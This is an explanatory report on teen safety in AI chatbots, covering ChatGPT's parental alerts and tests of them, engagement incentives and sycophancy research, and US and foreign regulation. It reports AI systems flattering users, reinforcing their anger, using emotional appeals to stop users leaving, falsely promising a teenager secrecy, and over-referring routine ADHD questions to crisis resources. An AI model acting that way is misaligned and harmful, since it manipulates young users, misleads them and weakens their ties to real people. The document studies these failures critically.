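The alerts now cover more than self-harm. In July 2026, OpenAI began telling parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. It does not intend this rule to apply to fiction, gaming or general anger. In August it announced eating disorder alerts, which also go through human reviewers. A newer set, still rolling out, covers conversations ChatGPT ends and accounts it suspends over a serious concern about violence.

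### Other people an alert can reach

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user nominate one other adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept. If software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways the user could start the conversation. Reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short message without any chat details, and OpenAI aims for them to decide within an hour. Users under 18 can't use the feature, so a 17-year-old who trusts her aunt more than her father can't nominate her aunt until she turns 18.

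Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) calls the controls Character.AI introduced in March 2025 similar to OpenAI's, but their main feature was a weekly email showing parents how long their teenager had spent on the app and with which characters. Parents could not learn from this email that their teenager had mentioned suicide.

Some alerts go to schools. Gaggle, an American company, sells software that scans what pupils write in their school accounts, at home as well as in class. When it detects possible self-harm or violence, a human reviewer checks the text and passes it to school staff. In urgent cases Gaggle phones the staff, and if nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the pupil. A counsellor can fetch a pupil from a lesson within minutes, which a parent at work can't do. But staff see the flagged text, and pupils can't easily stop using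 an account they need for homework.

As a last resort, the company can contact the emergency services directly. When OpenAI launched parental alerts, it was still working out when to do this, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent. Its current guide for families leaves the emergency call to the parent. A company that makes the call has to know where the user is, and a police visit can frighten a teenager who expected a private conversation. Many Koko users gave that fear as a reason for not using a crisis service.

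### Which teenagers the alerts cover

OpenAI doesn't check ages at sign-up. It moves a user into ChatGPT for Teens if she gives an age from 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that she is under 18. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, lists the signals behind that estimate, including account age, hours of use, conversation topics and stated age. OpenAI promised in 2025 to apply teenage settings whenever it was unsure. Adults whom the software mistakes for minors can prove their age through an outside service.

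The institute tried to trigger this change on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, its testers wrote about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and told ChatGPT they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes repeated their age back to them, but none of the accounts moved into the teenage version. A week may be too short for software that relies partly on long-term habits. Ignoring a stated age is harder to excuse, and on Claude.ai a stated age is enough to trigger a review.

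Better age prediction would not be enough to produce alerts, because a teenager in the right version of ChatGPT also needs a linked parent. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT for Teens is intended to be safe even without parental controls, but a family that never links accounts gets no alerts. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports "encouraging engagement from families" but gives no numbers. The Youth AI Safety Institute is less hopeful in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), because parental controls on social media have not helped most families, who don't understand or adopt them. If one teenager in five had a linked account, the parents of the other four-fifths would get no alerts even if the system detected every teenager in danger.

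### What happened when testers tried to set off an alert

Common Sense Media published its test of the alerts on 7 October 2026. It created more than a dozen free ChatGPT accounts with no chat history, gave each a teenager's age, and linked each to a parent's account. Testers played four characters: a 14-year-old who wanted to end her life, a 13-year-old who cut herself, a 17-year-old who was starving herself and a 16-year-old who made herself vomit. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Every one described the danger explicitly, but no parent account received an alert.

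Alerts did arrive for two accounts that testers had used for weeks to run the institute's standard mental health prompts. The first account was used before ChatGPT for Teens launched. Psychiatrists had judged that 541 of its 990 prompts called for crisis resources, and the parent account received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. The second account was used after the launch, and 251 of its 450 prompts called for crisis resources. Its two alerts arrived within an hour of testing on those topics, but neither gave the time of the conversation. OpenAI sent no more alerts as the testers kept writing about suicide and eating disorders.

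The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on a history of sensitive conversations, not on how serious any one message is. If so, a girl who has used ChatGPT only for homework could tell it for the first time that she is suicidal, and her mother would not be alerted.

OpenAI rejected the findings, saying that most of the testing may have started and finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, and then added the delay to its help pages. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, the company attributed the delay to safety and the demands of running the service at scale. Common Sense Media replied that some, but not all, of its new accounts had been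 linked for longer than three hours, and that none had received a timely alert.

The test doesn't fully settle the dispute. The two accounts that produced alerts had weeks of sensitive history, but they also had many more chances to trigger an alert, and at least part of that history came long after any activation delay. Only the new accounts linked for more than three hours can separate the two explanations, and the institute gives no number for them. Eating-disorder alerts began only on 10 September, so earlier conversations about food could not have triggered one. A cleaner test would link every account a day in advance, give half of them weeks of homework questions and the other half weeks of sensitive conversations, and then run the same script on all of them.

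Still, explicit talk of suicide on an account that had been linked long enough should have produced an alert, and OpenAI didn't explain in its reply why it didn't. The delay is also a fault, because a parent may well link the accounts on the evening they become worried, when they most need the alerts to work. The settings page could at least show them when alerts will start.

Alerts can be fast on a smaller scale. In the institute's tests of mental health apps made for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. ChatGPT has far more users, and OpenAI says its alerts are not real-time monitoring. Parents may miss this. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that he fears they will hear that "this chatbot will tell you if your kid is in trouble". A father who believes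 this may take the absence of an alert as proof that his son is fine. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, as ABC News notes, and advised it on parental controls, so it had little to gain from such a harsh verdict.

### How many alerts would be false

Making the system more sensitive would identify more teenagers in danger, but it would also alarm more families unnecessarily. The balance between the two depends heavily on how rare serious risk is.

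Suppose that a million teenagers with linked accounts use ChatGPT in a given week. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users of all ages have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, 1,500 of the million are at serious risk and 998,500 are not. OpenAI has not published how often its alerts miss a teenager in danger or go out by mistake. If we assume the system detects 90% of those at risk, it sends 1,350 true alerts and misses 150 teenagers.

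| Assumed false-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,350 | About 1,000 | 57% |
| 1% | 1,350 | About 10,000 | 12% |

Even if a system wrongly flags only one safe teenager in a hundred, about seven of every eight alerts it sends would be false. OpenAI makes the same point using the example of a rare disease, for which even a very good test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

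The errors also add up over time. If mistakes fell on teenagers at random, a weekly false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean that about 5% of families received at least one false alert within a year. At a weekly rate of 1%, about 41% would. In practice, the mistakes would probably cluster. A boy who writes horror stories might set off repeated false alerts, and his parents would soon stop reading them.

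Human review can remove many of these errors, but it takes a lot of labor. Suppose that reviewers receive all of the roughly 11,300 cases in the second row, dismiss 90% of the false ones and wrongly dismiss 5% of the true ones. Parents would then get about 1,280 true alerts and 1,000 false ones. At ten minutes a case, the work would take around 1,900 hours a week, or 47 full-time reviewers for every million linked teenagers, and some of them would have to work overnight.

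The 0.15% is uncertain, and the rate among teenagers may differ. If the rate were twice as high among teenagers with linked accounts, the share of true alerts would rise to about 73% in the first row and 21% in the second. Some "false" alerts will also do good, because a teenager who isn't suicidal may be miserable enough to welcome an adult checking on her, but others will start arguments over something written as a joke.

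### Whether alerts make teenagers say less

The best evidence on privacy and disclosure comes from medicine. In a 1997 experiment, the physician Carol Ford and colleagues played a recording of a doctor's appointment to 562 pupils at Californian high schools. Some heard the doctor promise complete confidentiality, some heard a promise with exceptions for serious danger, and some heard no promise. Of those who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to tell such a doctor about sex, drugs or their mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard none. Of those who heard the complete promise, 72% were willing to return, compared with 62% of those who heard the conditional one and 53% of those who heard none.

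Telling teenagers about the limits of privacy put some of them off, but saying nothing about privacy put off more. The pupils were imagining a doctor's appointment, and many teenagers expect less privacy from an app than from a doctor. Still, the effect plausibly runs in the same direction for a chatbot, especially for a user who chose it because her parents wouldn't know.

Research on school monitoring points the same way but doesn't establish how large the effect is. In 2021 the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, surveyed high-school students in the United States. Among those whose schools monitored them, 58% agreed that they didn't share their true thoughts or ideas online because of the monitoring. The question covered thoughts and ideas of every kind, not only requests for help. School staff interviewed for a 2023 RAND report said the software had identified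 students whom nobody would otherwise have noticed, but the researchers found little evidence on how accurate these products are or whether they prevent suicide.

The Associated Press examined nearly 1,200 incidents that Gaggle had flagged to schools in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials had judged almost two-thirds of them to be of no concern, and more than 200 came from homework. A true alert can have severe consequences. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led the authorities to take pupils to hospital without consent in 72 cases. This may have been the right decision for some of those pupils, but it may also have taught others never to write such a thing again.

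A teenager who dislikes ChatGPT's alerts can avoid them more easily than a pupil with a school account can. Her parent finds out if she unlinks her account, but she can open a second one with a false age or use another company's chatbot. If a fifth of the 1,500 teenagers at risk did this, even perfect detection would produce only 1,200 true alerts, fewer than the 1,350 in the table. A company may therefore reach more teenagers in danger by keeping their trust than by improving its classifier.

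### When the linked parent is the danger

One of the institute's four characters, 14-year-old Amara, has lost her mother and lives with an abusive father. In her script, she warns that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The test counted the missing alert as a failure. For a real girl in her position, alerting her father could have been worse than sending no alert.

Her father may have pressed her to accept the link. If she ends it, OpenAI tells him, and he may want to know what she is hiding. OpenAI's published guides list no other recipient for a teenager's alert, although its reviewers are well placed to notice the problem before an alert is sent.

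Reviewers should check for any sign that the linked parent is a source of harm, and withhold the alert if they find one. ChatGPT could then help the user reach a safe adult outside the home or a child helpline, and the company could contact child protection services, or the emergency services if the user is in immediate danger. Some teenagers will invent abuse to stop an alert. Withholding alerts in response to such claims will occasionally leave a good parent uninformed, but a reviewer can still make sure someone else responds.

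This would be much easier if OpenAI let teenagers name a second adult in advance, as well as linking a parent. Patients in the hospital programme chose their own supporters, but staff then coached those adults. A 13-year-old on ChatGPT might name a man she met online. Asking a parent to approve the choice would defeat its purpose in an abusive home, so a school counsellor or a child protection charity might have to confirm it instead.

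### Telling the user before the alert goes out

ChatGPT warns adults with a trusted contact that it may notify that person. OpenAI's guide to parental controls describes no such warning for teenagers, who learn about the alerts when they link their accounts and may have forgotten by the time they matter. In one of the institute's tests, ChatGPT told a 16-year-old with a linked account that it wouldn't contact their parents. The model itself may not send the alerts, but a teenager will reasonably take that statement as a promise and feel deceived if their parents get an alert.

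Silent alerts have one advantage, which is that a user who knows an alert is coming may take back what she said, close the app or, in the worst case, act before anyone arrives. But the alert stops being secret as soon as her mother mentions it, and her friends may hear about it at school the next day. She and her friends would then know that the chatbot reports on them, but not what triggers a report.

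Nobody has compared alerts that teenagers know about with alerts sent without their knowledge. Until someone does, medical practice is the best guide. A good clinician explains the limits of confidentiality at the first appointment. If she has to tell a parent, she tells the patient first when it is safe, and asks how the patient would like the parent to be told.

An assistant can follow the same order. The company would tell the model whether the account is linked, so that it never promises secrecy it can't keep. When a user first hints at serious danger, the assistant might write, "I can't promise this stays between us. Your account is linked to your mum's, and if the people who review these chats think you're in serious danger, they may send her a short message. It won't include what you wrote. Would it be safe for her to know? If so, would you rather tell her yourself first?"

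If the user agrees to tell her mother herself, the assistant can help her write the first line. The review should continue in the meantime, because she may change her mind before she does. If she has already taken something or intends to act tonight, the assistant should give her the emergency number at once, and the company should alert a safe adult without waiting for her permission.

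## Removing the rewards for keeping young users talking

Parental alerts concern a small number of dangerous conversations, but a company's business aims can affect every reply. A designer may write careful rules for guiding the 14-year-old to her sister, and the company may then drop them because another version of the chatbot gets more use.

### How a business aim becomes a reply

Companion apps mostly earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they earn more when users stay longer or keep coming back. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) notes that many of these apps have sessions as long as those on gaming platforms but lose many users over time. This gives companies a strong reason to hold on to anyone about to leave.

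A company can end up with a chatbot that keeps a girl up at one in the morning without anyone intending it. Suppose the company runs an A/B test, in which random groups of users get different versions of its model. One version ends most replies with a question, and its users send 5% more messages. If the company launches whichever version raises use, it will keep the questions. After twenty such tests, the chatbot may be very good at prolonging conversations.

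Training on users' approval can have a similar effect. Companies turn ratings into a reward signal, a score that the model is trained to raise. A girl who has quarrelled with a friend may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that takes her side and a thumbs-down to one that suggests apologising, and the friend doesn't get to rate either. Researchers call the resulting tendency to flatter and agree "sycophancy", and they knew about it early. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models of human preferences often scored well-written flattery above more accurate answers.

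OpenAI says that it doesn't judge ChatGPT by how long people spend on it and that it wants them to leave once they have done what they came for, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT* (2025). But The Decoder reports in *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* that a *New York Times* investigation found the company had optimised ChatGPT to increase interaction. The Decoder adds that returning users remained a key measure of success.

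OpenAI can ignore time spent and still reward dependence if it measures success by how many users return each day. A girl who confides in ChatGPT for ten minutes every night adds little to the total time, but she counts as a returning user every day.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that as well as flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A girl who wants to post something furious in the old group chat needs a reply that does none of these things.

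In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive but had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Its later post explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, as Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports. Training has to balance all its reward signals, and OpenAI believes its changes weakened the main one, which had been keeping flattery in check.

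The checks before launch failed too. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI told its testers to focus on tone and style but didn't ask them to look for flattery. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users in the A/B tests liked it. Those tests were a poor safeguard because they measured what users enjoyed in the moment, which had also distorted the training.

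This is one company's account of its own mistake, and it concerns users of all ages, but it suggests two rules for a product for teenagers. The product's developer should not train the model on young users' ratings of personal conversations, and should be willing to stop a launch over an expert's doubts, even when users prefer the new version.

### What flattery does to a quarrel

A chatbot that always takes the user's side may also make her less willing to repair a friendship. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed what a user had done 49% more often than people did, on average. In disputes where Reddit users had agreed that the person asking was in the wrong, the models took that person's side 51% of the time. These models are now old, and newer ones may flatter less. ITIF cites research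 by Anthropic that found flattery in only 9% of its chatbot's answers.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict they recalled with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. Those who talked to a flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who talked to a critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. In the two experiments that used imagined disputes, willingness was 21% and 28% lower. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

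People still rated the flattering replies more highly and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. A company that trained on those ratings or counted return visits would therefore select the model that did more harm to users' relationships. Users' willingness to repair the conflict depended on whether the reply endorsed their behaviour, and was about the same whether the chatbot's tone was friendly or mechanical.

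Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a disapproving one but not with a neutral one, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral version in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one of their studies, 1,099 people discussed a conflict, and a single conversation with the flattering model made them no more likely to blame the other person and no worse at taking that person's perspective. Some of the benefit in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from the chatbot challenging the user. An assistant may help the girl more by asking how the quarrel looked to her friends than by merely not flattering her.

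Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Most of them discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day. People with the flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent just as much time with others, so the chatbot seems to have changed how they felt about other people's company.

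Another of their experiments is the most relevant to referrals. In it, 592 people discussed a problem with a chatbot and then thought about raising it with a friend, relative or partner. After talking to the flattering version, people expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through. Both effects were small, but a girl who feels this way has less reason to bring up the group chat on the walk to school, even if the assistant has suggested it.

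### Closing questions and goodbyes

Once the girl has decided to talk to her sister and picked a time, another question mostly gives her a reason to type again. With minors, the assistant should ask a question only when the answer would change the help it gives, and should end with a statement once the user has a plan.

Some companion apps go further and try to stop people leaving. De Freitas and colleagues tested six popular ones by having a language model play the user, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. They found replies that used emotional pressure to keep the user there after 59% of goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. They found none on the sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish.

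In the most common kind of appeal, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it implied that leaving would hurt it, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. These replies came after only four exchanges, so they didn't require a long relationship with the user.

To test whether the appeals work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When it replied with an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. When it hinted that it had more to say ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"), they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other appeals also kept people longer, but had smaller effects. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, while the more forceful appeals provoked angry replies. Enjoyment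 did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of those who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely, as if to spare the chatbot's feelings.

An extra minute and a half does an adult no harm, but the experiment didn't test what happens when a 14-year-old gets the same hint every night. De Freitas and colleagues found that people say goodbye more often in longer conversations, so an app that pressures users when they say goodbye will do so most often to those who already talk to it the most.

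The safer setting for a minor is a short farewell with no question and no new information. The one exception is when a user has been talking about suicide. "Goodbye" may then be a warning, so the assistant should ask whether she is safe and give her a crisis line before she goes.

### Notifications, streaks, memory and characters

A notification the user has asked for, such as a reminder to revise on Thursday, can be useful. A message saying that the AI companion misses the user is only meant to bring them back. For minors, companies should turn off every notification the user didn't request, except safety notices, and send none during school or at night.

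Parents with linked accounts can already set Quiet Hours on ChatGPT, when their teenager can't use it. That protects sleep, but the girl with the group chat would be locked out when she most wanted to use it and nobody else was awake. The lockout message should at least include a crisis line, and the app could let her save a note to show her sister in the morning.

Streaks, which count consecutive days of use, can help someone keep up a language course. They become a problem when the user loses something by missing a day, or when the app gives rewards at unpredictable times. ITIF warns that a child may give up sleep to chat enough to unlock a reward. It cites Colorado's HB 1263, a measure against unpredictable rewards. A safer design rewards students for finishing something, such as a set of practice problems, and has no streaks for personal conversation.

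Memory is harder to judge because a good referral often depends on it. If a girl plans to talk to her sister, the assistant has to remember the plan to ask later how it went. A girl who has told the assistant that her father hits her shouldn't have to repeat it. But OpenAI found that memory made flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

Deleting the memory wouldn't solve the problem. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations, yet people still felt better understood by the flattering one as the weeks passed. A company could instead let the assistant remember only what helps it refer a minor well, such as whom she trusts, who isn't safe and what she plans to do. She should be able to see and delete these notes. The assistant shouldn't use them to reopen a painful subject when she asks for help with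 chemistry.

Teenagers can use AI characters to write stories, practise French with a fictional waiter or rehearse an argument with a difficult friend. But a chatbot playing a character in a romance can also beg the user to stay without breaking its role. Companies differ in how much they allow. According to ITIF, Meta blocks teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves, while the customisation that OpenAI describes for ChatGPT for Teens covers accent colours and variations in voice.

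A character for minors should not play a romantic partner or express feelings about the user's absence. Its stories should end, because some teenagers on Reddit said they found Character.AI hard to leave when the stories went on forever. If a real problem comes up during a story, the chatbot should drop the character and answer as an AI.

### What OpenAI's teenage figures show

OpenAI introduced break reminders for all ChatGPT users in August 2025. In July 2026, it made them more frequent for teenagers in long sessions, according to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). The same post reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week, though those teenagers may also have personal conversations with it.

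OpenAI published its first report on teenage use on 7 October 2026. Teenagers spent an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

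The first two figures are reassuring about the typical teenager but less informative about the heaviest users, because an average can hide them. If 2% of teenagers spent three hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent 11 minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes. Among a million teenagers, that 2% would be 20,000 people. It also matters how often they have such long sessions, which Geo News doesn't report, and what they do in them. Three hours of revision before an exam is very different from three hours of roleplay every night. The figures may also miss some of the teenagers most at risk, because they exclude companion apps and may count teenagers who gave a false age as adults.

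The figure on break reminders doesn't show that the reminders work, because a teenager who has been typing for an hour may be about to stop anyway. To measure the effect, OpenAI would need to know how many equally long conversations end within five minutes without a reminder.

Two invented cases, both equally consistent with OpenAI's figure, show how much depends on this. If half of the conversations that reach the reminder would have ended within five minutes without it, the reminder did nothing. If half would instead have gone on for at least another 30 minutes, and users leave at a steady rate, only about 11% would have ended within five minutes, so the reminder made stopping in that time roughly four times as likely.

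A short trial could settle whether the break reminder works. OpenAI could withhold it from a random tenth of conversations and compare how many end within five minutes of when it was due, with and without it. It should also measure total use for the rest of the evening, since a girl might put her phone down for five minutes and then talk until two in the morning.

A reminder might also work better if it gave the user a reason to put the phone down, for example: "You wanted to catch your sister before school, so this might be a good place to leave it." OpenAI could test that wording against the standard one in the same trial.

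### What the law requires

American states have moved faster than Congress. By August 2026 they had nearly 100 bills specifically about chatbots, according to ITIF, but most of the duties already in force concern crises and disclosure. The table separates these from duties about dependence or contact with people.

| Measure | Status | Dependence or human contact | Disclosure and other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
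| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Break reminders for known minors at least every three hours; referral to crisis services | Telling minors that the chatbot is an AI; annual reports on crisis referrals |
| New York, companion law | In force since November 2025 | Referral to crisis services | Telling users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours |
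| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Opened September 2025 | None | Seven companies must answer questions about their products |
| GUARD Act (US) | Passed a Senate committee in April 2026 | Would ban companion chatbots for minors | Would require age checks |
| CHATBOT Act (US) | Introduced April 2026 | Would let parents limit time and switch off rewards and notifications | Would ban targeted advertising |
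| KIDS Act (US) | Passed the House in June 2026 | Would require crisis referrals | Would have the Federal Trade Commission publish advice on using chatbots |
| China, rules on human-like AI | Draft published December 2025 | Would forbid companies to design for addiction or to replace social contact; reminders after two hours | Would require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI |
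| Australia, online safety codes | In force for chatbots since March 2026 | None directly | Age checks and limits on sexual and self-harm material |

California's break reminder is the clearest US legal requirement addressing dependence on AI, but it appears late in a session. By OpenAI's figures, fewer than 2% of teenagers on ChatGPT have sessions long enough to reach it. A girl who chats from 1:00 to 2:30 a.m. every night would never see it.

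The crisis duties in the two state laws direct people to human help only when they show signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. No duty in either law would lead an assistant to suggest that a girl upset about a group chat talk to her sister. California's annual reports count the crisis referrals a company issues but don't track whether anyone reached help.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. The orders don't require any company to change its product, but the answers could support later action.

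China's draft goes furthest in addressing dependence. It would also require a human to take over when a user clearly says they intend to die, and would bar companies from obstructing users who want to leave, which seems to cover the more forceful appeals chatbots make when users say goodbye. Australia's codes mainly control what a chatbot may show children or discuss with them, so a companion chatbot that never mentions sex or self-harm could still encourage a 13-year-old to talk to it all evening.

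Two state proposals, neither enacted as of August 2026, target flattery. California's SB 1119 would stop chatbots from being "excessively sycophantic", and New York's S9051 would ban features that put flattery first. ITIF objects that nobody can define sycophancy precisely, since one user may find a "please" polite and another fawning. That is a fair criticism of a law about tone, but Cheng and colleagues measured something narrower, the share of a model's clear verdicts that endorse what the user did. A regulator could ask companies to publish that number before a launch.

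ITIF also opposes mandatory break reminders because streaming services can choose whether to show them. It wants parents to control time limits, rewards and flattery instead. Parents know their own children better than a legislature does, but parental controls, like alerts, don't help teenagers whose parents never open the settings.

### Whether safety can pay

Companies may need little pressure to remove the rewards for keeping young users talking if users leave products that manipulate them. The GPT-4o update is some evidence for this. Users complained within days, and OpenAI concluded that its reliance on quick approval had led to dissatisfaction over time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

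De Freitas and colleagues tested the idea by showing 1,137 adults a goodbye from an invented companion app and asking whether they would stop using it. The table shows their answers alongside how long people in the earlier experiment stayed after each kind of reply.

| Reply to "goodbye" | Average time people stayed | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 45.6 |
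| Hint of something more to say | 98 seconds | 43.0 |
| Complaint about leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 47.9 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 60.2 |
| Plea not to leave | 42 seconds | 70.0 |
| Pretending to hold the user back | 63 seconds | 73.8 |

Begging and pretending to use force put people off, so a company that cares about its reputation has reason to remove them. The hint kept people longest, and the researchers detected no harm to the company from using it. Participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but not by enough to make them want to quit. These were adults judging a single message, and teenagers may be less likely to notice the tactic.

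Flattery is similar to the hint in this respect. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Competition for users will therefore remove the crude tactics sooner than the pleasant ones.

Lawsuits give companies another reason to be careful. Geo News reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion and limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, settling claims that it had designed them to addict children. Paying that much can outweigh years of revenue from teenagers' extra use. But the settlement came long after many of those children had grown up, and a small company may be unable to pay such a sum.

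The best commercial case for safety may be that parents and schools, who often decide what a younger teenager can use, have no reason to favor a chatbot that keeps her awake. Geo News reports that teenagers with access to ChatGPT's teenage version sent more messages about education, which suggests that a company can give them reasons to return other than comfort. Flourish shows that an app can let people leave, but it had no advertising or paid extras when De Freitas and colleagues tested it, so it doesn't show that an app can do this and make a profit.

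A company can change what counts as success for users under 18 before the law requires it to. When deciding which version to launch, it could ignore how often these users return and how many messages they send, and treat a rise in their use after 11 p.m. as a reason to delay. It could also pay product teams for results that don't depend on how much the app is used, such as how many students finish their work and close it. Some of the versions teenagers like best would then never launch, and the company would have to accept losing some teenagers to a rival that flatters them more.

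## Testing whether young users reach people

A company that stops judging its assistant by how often teenagers return needs another way to judge it. If the aim is for the 14-year-old to talk to her sister, a tester could measure four things.

| Measure | Success for the girl with the group chat | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | The reply names a person or asks about one | The reply |
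| Fit | The suggestion suits her problem: her sister in the morning, not a crisis line | The whole conversation, and somebody qualified to judge it |
| Contact | She tells her sister what happened | An answer from her some days later |
| Benefit | She feels better, or has made up with her friends | Answers over several weeks, and a similar group for comparison |

Nearly all published tests of chatbots that young people use measure only mention or fit, because testers can measure both without involving young people. The trials on Koko and the Dutch helpline's website came closer to measuring contact, but only with crisis services.

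### ChatGPT before and after its teenage version

Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute could not set off ChatGPT's parental alerts on new accounts. The institute also treated the launch of ChatGPT for Teens as a natural experiment. Its testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch, in July and early August 2026, and the rest after it, from 25 August to 28 September. The mental health part used 390 different prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these called for a crisis resource, and testers recorded what the replies to those 201 contained.

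| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fourth row shows the institute's main finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals it should have made. It had missed almost as many before the launch. The three-point fall is about six of the 201 prompts, which could easily be chance.

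The last row shows that ChatGPT became more likely to suggest a trusted adult. The main finding leaves out this improvement because the institute did not class a trusted adult as a crisis resource, but of all the rows, this one bears most directly on whether ChatGPT points teenagers toward people they know. The rise doesn't make up for the missing professionals, since a teenager who hears voices needs a clinician as well as her mother.

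The averages also obscure large changes in opposite directions. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression, from 64% to 32% on psychosis, and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, where a hotline matters most. On substance use, it rose from 4% to 58%.

Other changes affect whether a teenager would act on a reply. Replies became about half as long, but on matched prompts their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth, which is hard for a 13-year-old in distress to read. Fewer replies told the user to act at once. The institute's clinicians still judged much of the advice sound. For example, ChatGPT repeatedly urged a tester with symptoms of an eating disorder to tell her mother and see a paediatrician.

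ChatGPT also made unnecessary referrals. The clinicians thought none of the 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) called for a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one in reply to 27. A boy who gets a crisis resource whenever he mentions losing his homework may stop reading such suggestions before he needs one.

The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it. An OpenAI spokesperson said in *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) that the testing did not accurately reflect how the safeguards work in practice. OpenAI also said its own larger data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the same period.

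Both sets of figures could be right. The institute sent the same prompts twice, while OpenAI described what real users saw. The number of times teenagers saw a hotline could rise because more teenagers joined or more of them wrote about suicide, even if ChatGPT became less likely to name a hotline in any given conversation. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing the share of high-risk conversations in which a hotline appeared, before and after the launch.

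The institute acknowledges weaknesses in the comparison. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new settings for teenagers may not have caused the differences. The company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, in the middle of the second round. The institute also didn't calculate how often its scorers agreed.

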